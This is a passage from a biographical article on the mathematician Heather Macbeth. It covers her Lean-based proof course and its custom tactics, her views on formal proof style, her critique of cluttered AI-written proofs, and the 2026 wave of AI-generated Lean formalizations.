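    (x + y) ^ 2 = (x - y) ^ 2 + 4 * (x * y) := by ring
    -- substitute the two given facts
    _ = 4 ^ 2 + 4 * 1 := by rw [diff, prod]
    -- do the arithmetic
    _ = 20 := by ring
```

The first line introduces $x$ and $y$ and the given facts, named `diff` and `prod`. The second line states the goal. The word `calc` begins a calculation, and each underscore stands for the right-hand side of the previous step. Lines beginning with two dashes are comments, which Lean ignores. Each step ends with its justification. The tactic `ring` proves algebraic rearrangements, and `rw` (for "rewrite") substitutes using the facts named in brackets. If a student makes an algebra mistake or names the wrong fact, Lean shows a red underline.

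Macbeth gives three reasons for using Lean with beginners. The first is immediate feedback, which matters more in proofs than in calculus because a small slip halfway through a proof can make the rest useless. The second is the infoview, a window that lists what the student knows at each point and what remains to prove, which beginners easily confuse on paper. The third is that the tactics determine how much detail a proof needs. In an ordinary textbook this is partly a matter of taste, but here each tactic stands for one permitted step.

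The need to write everything in Lean also affected the order of topics. Calculations come first because they translate easily and because students often struggle with them, particularly with inequalities. For example, suppose that $n\ge5$ and a student wants to show that $n^2>2n+11$. A tempting attempt is

$$n^2\ge5^2>2\cdot5+11\le2n+11.$$

Each step is true, but the last inequality sign points the other way, so the chain doesn't show how $n^2$ compares with $2n+11$. A correct proof replaces only one factor of $n$ by 5 at first: $n^2\ge5n=2n+3n\ge2n+15>2n+11$. The book also asks readers to type the wrong version into Lean and check that Lean rejects it.

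Chapters 2 and 4 introduce the rules of logic gradually, through problems about numbers. Chapter 2, *Proofs with structure*, covers intermediate steps, lemmas and proof by cases. Parity and divisibility come next, in Chapter 3, because they need only a few kinds of reasoning. Chapter 5 treats logic as a topic of its own, after students have been using it for some time. The rest of the book covers induction, number theory (including the irrationality of $\sqrt2$), functions, sets and relations.

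### Which tactics students get

Macbeth did not teach the Lean that Mathlib's contributors use. In *learn maths with lean*, a discussion that Matthew Pocock (2023) opened on Zulip, Macbeth explained having started from the arguments that students should write on paper and worked backwards to tactics that would represent them. Some were already in Mathlib. Others were too weak or too powerful, so Macbeth wrote new versions, with help from Mario Carneiro on the most interesting ones. The Mechanics of Proof's *Transitioning to mainstream Lean*, an appendix, lists the tactics that Macbeth deliberately weakened:

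| Tactic in the book | What it does | Mathlib's version | What Mathlib's version can also do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *numbers* | checks facts about particular numbers | *norm_num* | test divisibility and primality, reduce modulo $n$, handle some logic |
| *rel* | substitutes inequalities that the student names | *gcongr* | find the inequalities without being told |
| *addarith* | adds or subtracts terms on both sides | *linarith* | multiply by constants, combine many inequalities, find the relevant facts |
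| *exhaust* | finishes logical arguments without "for all" or "there exists" | *duper* | handle arguments with them |

An early exercise shows why this matters. Given $x+3\le2$ and $y+2x\ge3$, students must show that $y>3$. The book's solution has five steps:

$$y=(y+2x)-2x\ge3-2x=9-2(x+3)\ge9-2\cdot2>3.$$

A student could prove this in one line with *linarith* and learn nothing about inequalities. Macbeth allowed only tactics whose methods students at this level understand, which also ruled out *polyrith*, which uses advanced algebra to find combinations of equations. Macbeth also avoided tactics that produce steps nobody would write in English, such as *rw* when it is used to change the goal partway through a proof.

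Students also got some tactics that Mathlib does not have. If $t^2=3t$ and $t\ge1$, the tactic *cancel* checks that $t$ is not zero and removes a factor of $t$ from both sides to give $t=3$. A Mathlib user would normally look up a lemma for this. Experts often write proofs as strings of such lemmas, some stated for abstract structures that beginners have never met. On a slide titled "Lemmas are a failure of imagination", Macbeth argues that Lean users should work out the method behind a sequence of lemmas and turn it into a tactic. The whole book uses fewer than 50 lemmas by name.

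This approach leaves out some of what Lean can do. A more experienced user can work backwards from the goal and let Lean help find a proof, whereas Macbeth's version makes students write something close to a finished solution. Macbeth thought this was right for people who do not yet know the conventions. Students who want to continue with Lean therefore have more to learn afterwards, which is why the book has the appendix.

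### How students fared

In April 2023, towards the end of the first term, Macbeth reported that students were learning induction and disproofs faster than before, and that most had mastered intricate calculations with inequalities and modular arithmetic, which had not happened when Macbeth taught without Lean. Even weaker students had begun to use words such as "hypothesis" and "goal" in conversation, and their written homework was easy to grade. Some, however, could solve problems on induction and disproof only with Lean as a "crutch". Macbeth was content with this, but it suggests that the skill did not always carry over to paper.

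These are one teacher's impressions of one small class. The students also had new lecture notes and a lot of individual help, which could explain some of the improvement. Macbeth does not appear to have published exam results for any of the four terms, or a comparison with a class taught without Lean.

Evidence from other courses is also thin. In *Human-Machine Collaboration in the Teaching of Proof*, Hanna, Larvor and Yan (2023) argued for using Lean with undergraduates but concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to tell whether the benefits outweighed the difficulties. Hanna and Yan had earlier surveyed nine professors who taught with Lean, all of whom said that it had helped and that they would continue. This is weak evidence, because they had all chosen to use Lean. Hanna and colleagues knew of only one systematic evaluation, by Athina Thoma and Paola Iannone at a single university.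 Thoma and Iannone concluded that Lean "may help" students to develop habits that lead to successful proofs.

### What it costs

Hanna and colleagues emphasize the burden on students, who have to learn Lean's command language as well as the mathematics and some elementary logic. Pocock wanted to use Lean to learn new subjects such as calculus. Kevin Buzzard, who teaches with Lean at Imperial College London, advised Pocock against learning mathematics and Lean at the same time because "the cognitive load is too great". Macbeth thought that a calculus course using Lean was possible, but that nobody had made one yet.

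Macbeth's restricted set of tactics reduces the load on students but creates work for the teacher. In *How to prove it in Lean*, a discussion that Assaf Kfoury (2023) began, Macbeth said the course had worked well but the custom tactics had taken "a ton of effort". Macbeth doubted anyone could teach a course like this to early undergraduates with standard Lean. Matthew Ballard, who had twice taught an introductory proof course with Lean, thought it could improve results. Ballard also recommended plenty of translation between Lean and English, because colleagues would still expect students to write and speak as mathematicians do now.

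Most of Macbeth's students also needed help with homework, in office hours or by email, and there was a two-hour session on the afternoon before each deadline. Macbeth thought it would be hard to teach more than 20 students for each member of staff who knew Lean well. The students used Lean through a website, so they did not have to install it. Even a professional mathematician, Jarod Alper (2025), found Lean hard to install, very time-consuming and frustrating to debug, but "exhilarating" when a proof worked.

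Automation may also hide the argument. According to the notes *On Lean and teaching* (2022), Patrick Massot warned at a July 2022 panel on teaching that students might produce an automatic proof without understanding anything. His solution is to have students write Lean in something close to natural language. In *Teaching mathematics using Lean* (2025), he named Macbeth as someone with similar goals, the main one being better proofs on paper.

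Other teachers have since used the book. *Introduction to Lean*, a lecture from a 2026 course, uses it for practice, and Lean's official website recommends it as further reading.

### *Anatomy of a Formal Proof*

Macbeth has also written an introduction to proof assistants for professional mathematicians, *Anatomy of a Formal Proof* (2024), with Jeremy Avigad, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz. It follows one small example to show what using a proof assistant is like. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are non-zero eigenvectors of a linear map $f$ with different eigenvalues, so that $f(x)=\mu x$ and $f(y)=\nu y$ with $\mu\ne\nu$. The claim is that $x$ and $y$ are linearly independent, meaning that $ax+by=0$ only if $a=b=0$.

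To prove it, we apply $f$ to $ax+by=0$, which gives $\mu ax+\nu by=0$. Subtracting $\nu$ times the original equation leaves $(\mu-\nu)ax=0$. Since $\mu-\nu$ and $x$ are not zero, $a=0$, and the same argument with $x$ and $y$ exchanged gives $b=0$. The Lean version is a short calculation in which general tactics such as *simp* fill in many of the details. Macbeth kept tactics of this kind from the Fordham students, but the readers here already know the mathematics.

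The four then try to generalize the theorem. The argument never divides by a number, so they replace the field of scalars with a ring, where division may not be possible. Lean reports errors at the steps that no longer work. From these errors they find that multiplication must be commutative, and that a scalar times a vector may be zero only if one of them is zero. With these two assumptions, the original proof works unchanged. They then extend the statement to any number of eigenvectors, search Mathlib, and find that it already contains essentially the same theorem. Avigad and colleagues admit that proof assistants take a long time to learn, and recommend that mathematicians get their students to help.

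### Workshops and summer schools

Macbeth has helped organize several events to teach Lean to mathematicians. One of these, Lean for the Curious Mathematician, took place in July 2022 at ICERM, a mathematics institute in Providence, Rhode Island. It was for mathematicians with no background in proof assistants, and ICERM's *Lean for the Curious Mathematician 2022* (2022) invited them to begin formalizing objects from their own research. Macbeth led a session on what people had already formalized and on coordinating projects. During the panel on teaching, held the same week, she suggested an exercise in which students read a proof on paper and work out what the goal is at a given point.

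Macbeth organized the two-week Berkeley summer school for graduate students in June 2023 with Avigad and Massot. It was held at SLMath, where Macbeth had worked with Biquard in 2016, when the institute had a different name. The programme (SLMath, 2023) scheduled lectures and exercises for the first week and participants' own projects for the second. Macbeth lectured on the basics of Lean, number theory, Fourier analysis, and integration and complex analysis.

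In May 2024 Macbeth and María Inés de Frutos Fernández ran a workshop in Edinburgh for women and mathematicians of minority gender. The host, ICMS, said the workshop aimed to build a community of women skilled in using proof assistants and to connect them with researchers in computational algebra. Beginners had Lean tutorials and worked on group projects, and there were also specialized lectures.

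With Avigad, Massot, Ursula Martin and Natarajan Shankar, Macbeth organized Big Proof, a programme on formalizing mathematics at scale held at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge in June 2025. An earlier Big Proof programme there, in 2017, considered how proof technology could help human mathematicians be creative. Also in June 2025, Macbeth, Antoine Chambert-Loir and Alex Kontorovich organized a two-week Lean workshop. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) reports that it took place at the foundation. In the first week, participants formalized undergraduate exercises, partly as a practical test of Mathlib. In the second, senior researchers joined them for more advanced projects.

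## Views on good formal proofs and on proofs written by AI

A proof assistant can establish that a formal proof is correct, but two correct proofs of the same theorem can differ greatly in how easy they are to read. Macbeth discussed this difference in a February 2023 talk at IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles. The abstract of *Algorithm and abstraction in formal mathematics* (Macbeth, 2023) begins with the paradox that the formal version of a proof is often both more abstract and more computational than the version on paper. Macbeth's paper of the same title (2024) argues that this reflects a different idea of good mathematical style. Mathlib's contributors discuss whether a proof is elegant or clever when they review one another's code, and they regard formal proofs as a way to explain mathematics as well as to certify it.

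### Proofs as recipes

Code that calls a tactic gives instructions for building part of a proof but does not show that part. Macbeth therefore compares a formal proof to a recipe, and holds that an attractive one has "a short and simple recipe", even if Lean produces a long proof by following it. Formalizers already leave tiny logical steps to tactics, and the proofs of a few famous theorems depend on enormous computer calculations. Macbeth's proposal concerns medium-sized calculations, which mathematicians could do by hand and usually would on paper.

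One example comes from the classification of the 17 wallpaper groups, the symmetry types of repeating patterns in the plane. For some patterns with rotations but no reflections, the classification depends on finding all whole numbers $2\le p\le q\le r$ with

$$\frac1p+\frac1q+\frac1r=1.$$

In their textbook, Conway, Burgiel and Goodman-Strauss argue from averages. If the three fractions are equal, each is $\frac13$ and the solution is $(3,3,3)$. Otherwise the largest, $\frac1p$, is more than $\frac13$, so $p=2$ and the other two add up to $\frac12$. Either both are $\frac14$, which gives $(2,4,4)$, or the larger, $\frac1q$, is more than $\frac14$. Then $q=3$, since $q=2$ would leave nothing for $\frac1r$, and the solution is $(2,3,6)$.

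Macbeth and Anne Baanen wrote a Lean proof that gives only the bounds and tells Lean to try every case:

1. Since $\frac1p$ is the largest of three fractions with sum 1, $\frac13\le\frac1p\le\frac12$. So $p$ is 2 or 3.
2. Since $\frac1q$ is at least half of what remains, $\frac12\left(1-\frac1p\right)\le\frac1q<\frac12$. If $p=3$, this leaves only $q=3$. If $p=2$, it leaves $q=3$ and $q=4$.
3. The equation determines $r$ from $\frac1r=1-\frac1p-\frac1q$. The results are $(3,3,3)$, $(2,3,6)$ and $(2,4,4)$.

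The Lean proof omits the lists of cases in steps 2 and 3 because Lean works them out. The textbook's remark about averages leaves a human reader with fewer cases to check, which is unnecessary when a computer checks them.

Macbeth makes the same point with the Kochen–Specker theorem from quantum mechanics. It states that one cannot colour the directions of three-dimensional space red and green so that any three mutually perpendicular vectors include exactly one green vector. Asher Peres found 33 vectors that cannot be coloured this way. He used symmetry to fix some of the colours, then deduced the rest one by one until he reached a contradiction. In 2005 John Harrison formalized the theorem in another proof assistant, HOL Light, without the symmetry argument. His proof picks an uncoloured vector, tries both colours, makes every deduction that follows, and repeats until all branches fail.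 Harrison defended this as convenient. Macbeth thinks it is also better style, because the search is easier to understand than the "baroque optimisations" that make it short enough to do by hand. A brute-force search may not explain why the theorem is true, but Macbeth saw no particular insight in a similar list of deductions on paper either.

### The Chebyshev example

The Chebyshev polynomials $T_n(x)$ satisfy $T_{n+2}=2xT_{n+1}-T_n$, starting from $T_0=1$ and $T_1=x$. Macbeth considers a formula for their products,

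$$2T_mT_{m+k}=T_{2m+k}+T_k,$$

which one can prove by induction on $m$. To prove it for $m+2$, one assumes it for $m$ and $m+1$ with every value of $k$. A normal paper would have a chain of five or so equalities, each of them easy to check, but with little sign of how the author found them. Macbeth's proof, which is in Mathlib, instead lists the facts that it uses. Two are cases of the assumption:

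$$2T_{m+1}T_{m+k+2}=T_{2m+k+3}+T_{k+1},\qquad 2T_mT_{m+k+2}=T_{2m+k+2}+T_{k+2}.$$

The other three are the recurrence for $T_{m+2}$, $T_{2m+k+4}$ and $T_{k+2}$. An algorithm then computes a Gröbner basis to decide whether one polynomial equation can be obtained from others by multiplying them by polynomials and adding the results. Here one can check by hand that it can. If one multiplies the first assumption by $2x$ and subtracts the second, then by the recurrence the left side becomes $2T_{m+2}T_{m+k+2}$ and the right side becomes $T_{2m+k+4}+T_k$, which gives the formula for $m+2$.

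The idea in this proof is to use the assumption with $k+1$ in one place and $k+2$ in the other, because the terms do not match with other choices. Macbeth argues that leaving the algebra to the algorithm makes this choice easier to see. In Lean the equations are already available to the algorithm. An author writing on paper could also leave the algebra to a computer, but would have to enter six polynomials in 11 variables into a separate program, and the reader would have to check that nothing had gone wrong.

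### The case for abstraction

Macbeth also argues that formal proofs should be more general than proofs on paper. Authors often avoid an unfamiliar abstraction because readers find it hard to absorb and cannot be sure that it applies. In a formal library, a reader can look up the full theory immediately, and Lean has already checked that the conditions for applying it hold. Macbeth accepts that unfamiliar abstractions are still psychologically difficult.

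The main example is the Lax–Milgram theorem, which mathematicians use to show that certain differential equations have exactly one solution. Let $H$ be a real Hilbert space and let $B[u,v]$ be linear in each of $u,v\in H$, with $|B[u,v]|\le\alpha\|u\|\|v\|$ and $B[u,u]\ge\beta\|u\|^2$ for some positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Then, for every continuous linear function $f$ from $H$ to the real numbers, exactly one $u\in H$ satisfies $B[u,v]=f(v)$ for all $v\in H$.

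The proof constructs a linear map $A$ with $B[u,v]=\langle Au,v\rangle$ and shows that it is a bijection. The condition on $B[u,u]$ gives

$$\beta\|u\|^2\le\langle Au,u\rangle\le\|Au\|\,\|u\|,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\beta\|u\|\le\|Au\|.$$

One then needs to know that $A$ never sends two different vectors to the same place and that its range is closed, meaning the range contains the limit of every convergent sequence in it. Macbeth quotes lecture notes that prove this directly. If $Au_1,Au_2,\dots$ converges to $w$, its terms get close together. By the inequality, so do $u_1,u_2,\dots$, which therefore converge to some $u$, and $Au=w$ because $A$ is continuous.

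Hardly any of this argument uses the Hilbert space. It works for any uniformly continuous function $f$ from a complete metric space to another metric space if $\beta\,d(x_1,x_2)\le d(f(x_1),f(x_2))$ for all $x_1$ and $x_2$. Yury Kudryashov noticed the pattern in 2020 while formalizing the contraction mapping theorem. He named such functions antilipschitz and wrote a short theory of them for Mathlib. When Daniel Roca González added the Lax–Milgram theorem in 2022, this step took one sentence: $A$ is uniformly continuous and antilipschitz, so it is injective and has closed range.

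Macbeth compares writing for Mathlib to writing an encyclopaedia. Someone writing a single article may never encounter a second use of an argument, but a second use will probably turn up in a library built from the axioms. Macbeth's work with van Doorn on smooth vector bundles is another example, though she admits that their proof is more obscure than would be acceptable on paper.

The essay is explicitly subjective. Its five examples come mostly from Mathlib, and Macbeth did not test whether readers find the formal versions easier. It covers only proofs of a fixed statement, not how to choose definitions or organize a theory.

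### Is the detail worth knowing?

In 2025, Macbeth repeated part of the argument in Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI*, saying that a lot of research mathematics "is actually computation". If tactics or AI take over the computation, mathematicians can focus more on explaining the main ideas.

Andrew Granville, a number theorist in Montreal, worried about what would be lost. He said that he owed his own understanding to "getting your hands dirty" rather than to the bigger picture. He thought abstraction works best for people who also know the practical side. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto expected a split between rigour on paper and rigour in one's head, and said he would have to accept not understanding the details.

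Macbeth's teaching suggests she would agree with some of this. At Fordham she kept powerful tactics from students who did not yet understand the methods behind them. The essay is about readers who already know what a case check or a Gröbner basis does and gain little from seeing another one. Granville's objection still applies to research, where it may not be clear in advance which calculations are routine.

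### Committees on AI and the move to Imperial

By then Macbeth had served on two committees on AI and mathematics. One planned a public workshop that the US National Academies held online on 12–14 June 2023. According to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence to Assist Mathematical Reasoning* (2023), the committee's other members included Terence Tao, Yann LeCun (then at Meta) and the chair, Petros Koumoutsakos of Harvard. Macbeth moderated the closing panel, on what mathematical organizations could do. Most of her recorded contributions are questions, but the National Academies' *Roles for Stakeholders* (2023) reports that she suggested computerized proofs might speed up the review of papers, and concluded that mathematicians need new approaches in addition to traditional ones.

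The other was an advisory group of the American Mathematical Society (AMS), on which Macbeth served from 2023 to 2025. The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI and Scholarly Societies* (2023) reports that Bryna Kra, the society's president, convened the group and Akshay Venkatesh chaired it. The AMS's *Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical Community* describes the group's remit as the effects of AI on research, publishing, education and the mathematical community, and the role of mathematics in developing AI. Two members wrote an AMS white paper on AI policy, *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence with Mathematics* (Carlsson and Saxe, 2024). Macbeth was not one of them, so the paper's recommendations on funding and responsible AI are not evidence of her views. She has been on the society's Committee on Publications since 2025.

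Macbeth taught at Fordham in the fall of 2024 and was at Imperial College London by April 2025. In August 2026, Macbeth's homepage listed the Imperial job as Senior Lecturer in Pure Mathematics, on leave from Fordham. A Simons Foundation photo caption from June 2026 mentions only Fordham, but the homepage is better evidence.

### The 2025 talk on proofs written by AI

On 27 April 2025 Macbeth spoke at a workshop at ICERM on autoformalization, the use of AI to formalize mathematics. The slides of *Proofs and the tools they use* (Macbeth, 2025) begin with a "coming dystopia" in which mathematicians can prove some lemmas at the push of a button, but the proofs are terrible. Macbeth quoted a fear Alex Kontorovich had described at the 2023 workshop, that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis in a million lines of incomprehensible code and mathematicians would spend the rest of their lives trying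 to understand it.

Macbeth took Lean proofs of competition problems from recent AI papers and set them beside her own versions. She did not name the systems, since she was quoting mostly to criticize and thought that their developers deserved credit for publishing examples at all. In one problem, from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) of 1987, $x$ and $y$ are integers with

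$$y^2+3x^2y^2=30x^2+517,$$

and the task is to find $3x^2y^2$. The equation rearranges to $(y^2-10)(3x^2+1)=507$, so $y^2\le517$ and $y$ lies between $-22$ and $22$. Macbeth's version states these bounds and has Lean check the cases. For a variation on a 1962 Olympiad problem, about the inequality $\sqrt{3-x}-\sqrt{x+1}>\frac12$, she needed one intermediate observation, that $\sqrt{x+1}<\frac74-2x$.

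Much of the AI-written proof of a 2001 AIME problem was irrelevant. Macbeth attributed this to the model not understanding the full strength of the tactics it was using, *linarith* and *simp*, and she found the same fault in the earlier examples. The developers had rewarded these systems only for finding proofs, not for making them short or good. Macbeth thought AI might learn to trim the obvious clutter with a little effort, and cited work on this by Jeremy Avigad and others. The harder problem was to identify which of the remaining styles people understand best, and to reward AI for using them.

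Macbeth's own preference was for a few steps, each calling a standard algorithm with a precise scope. A 1990 AIME problem asks for the positive solution of

$$\frac1{x^2-10x-29}+\frac1{x^2-10x-45}-\frac2{x^2-10x-69}=0.$$

Macbeth cleared the denominators and used a Gröbner basis calculation to get $(x-13)(x+3)=0$. Since $x$ is positive, it must be 13.

The most striking rewrite is of problem 6 from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the sides of a triangle, one has to prove that

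$$a^2b(a-b)+b^2c(b-c)+c^2a(c-a)\ge0.$$

Macbeth started from a different expression:

$$\begin{aligned}&(a+b-c)(c+a-b)(c-a)^2\\&\quad+(b+c-a)(a+b-c)(a-b)^2\\&\quad+(c+a-b)(b+c-a)(b-c)^2.\end{aligned}$$

Any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, so the factors in front of the squares are positive and the expression cannot be negative. Expanding it and halving the result gives the left side of the required inequality. For $a=2$, $b=3$ and $c=4$, Macbeth's expression is $12+5+15=32$ and the left side is $-12-36+64=16$. The proof is very easy to follow, but a person would need considerable skill to find the expression. Macbeth described the style as hard for humans to write but easy to read.

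Few AI-written proofs looked like this, and Macbeth offered some guesses about why. Some of the tactics were fairly new, such as *polyrith*, which calls the Gröbner basis algorithm, and *positivity*, both of which date from 2022. Users also replace a call to *polyrith* with the combination of equations it finds, so the call disappears from the finished code and may never have appeared in models' training data. People rarely write in this style in ordinary mathematical English, either. Macbeth did not test these guesses, and a few examples chosen for criticism cannot show how common the faults were.

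### AI-written Lean in 2026

AI systems soon went far beyond competition problems. People took about 20 work-years to formalize the proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, in roughly 500,000 lines. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took the company's AI 11 days and has 13 million lines. Anthropic announced it on 4 September 2026. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code.

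On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with major consequences for the prime numbers. The proof, which he had found with the company's model Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean, nearly seven times the size of Mathlib and 17 times the length in Kontorovich's nightmare. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), there was no paper for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct and said they looked forward to work explaining its ideas.

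That work began almost at once, much of it with AI. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, lists several results from the first ten days:

- Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic rewrote the proof in about 300,000 lines, with a reading guide.
- Michael Rubinstein directed AI models in writing a 265-page explanation, and later a 45-page outline of the shorter proof.
- Jimmie Adriazola produced a 73-page account that identifies the steps it takes on trust.

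AI can therefore remove a lot of clutter, as Macbeth thought it might. But 300,000 lines is about an eighth of Mathlib, and a shorter proof does not necessarily have a simple recipe. Tao distinguishes a theorem's first proof from its "right proof", and considers finding the right one the most valuable part of the process.

Mathematicians have been simplifying other AI proofs too. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a competition to shorten OpenAI's proof of a result in number theory, on a problem that Granville had spent decades trying to solve. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, shortened the proof to three pages by looking for more elementary methods. Bryce Kerr, who wrote another version, first asks AI for the main ideas and then tries to fill in the details himself, which preserves some of the work that Granville valued.

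Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton are much more hostile. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" that uses up scarce human attention. Their objection is strongest against code that nobody has read and weaker against Mathlib, whose contributors review and rework one another's proofs, as Macbeth emphasized in 2024.

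Unread code also causes trouble when others want to build on it. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard discusses an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them not in Mathlib, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result.

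How much readability matters depends partly on what the code is for. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) uses AI-written Lean to check parts of long papers on differential equations separately before relying on them in the rest of the argument. Taylor reports that the code was extremely poor in February 2026 and had improved dramatically by November. Taylor still thinks that people who formalize a theorem to Mathlib's standard, which includes finding the best use of tactics, may understand it most deeply.

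In 2020, when people had to enter every definition and proof by hand, Macbeth told Quanta Magazine, "It will likely be decades before this is a research tool." It took about six years, mainly because AI took over much of the manual work on which Macbeth had expected progress to depend. Mathlib still mattered a great deal, since it is the only library on which the Riemann proof directly depends. Buzzard suspects that he would not have believed Taylor's account if he had seen it in 2024.

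Macbeth does not appear to have commented publicly on AI risk or regulation, or on these developments in 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities issued their statement on the Riemann hypothesis without individual signatures, so the fact that she is a maintainer does not show that she helped write it.
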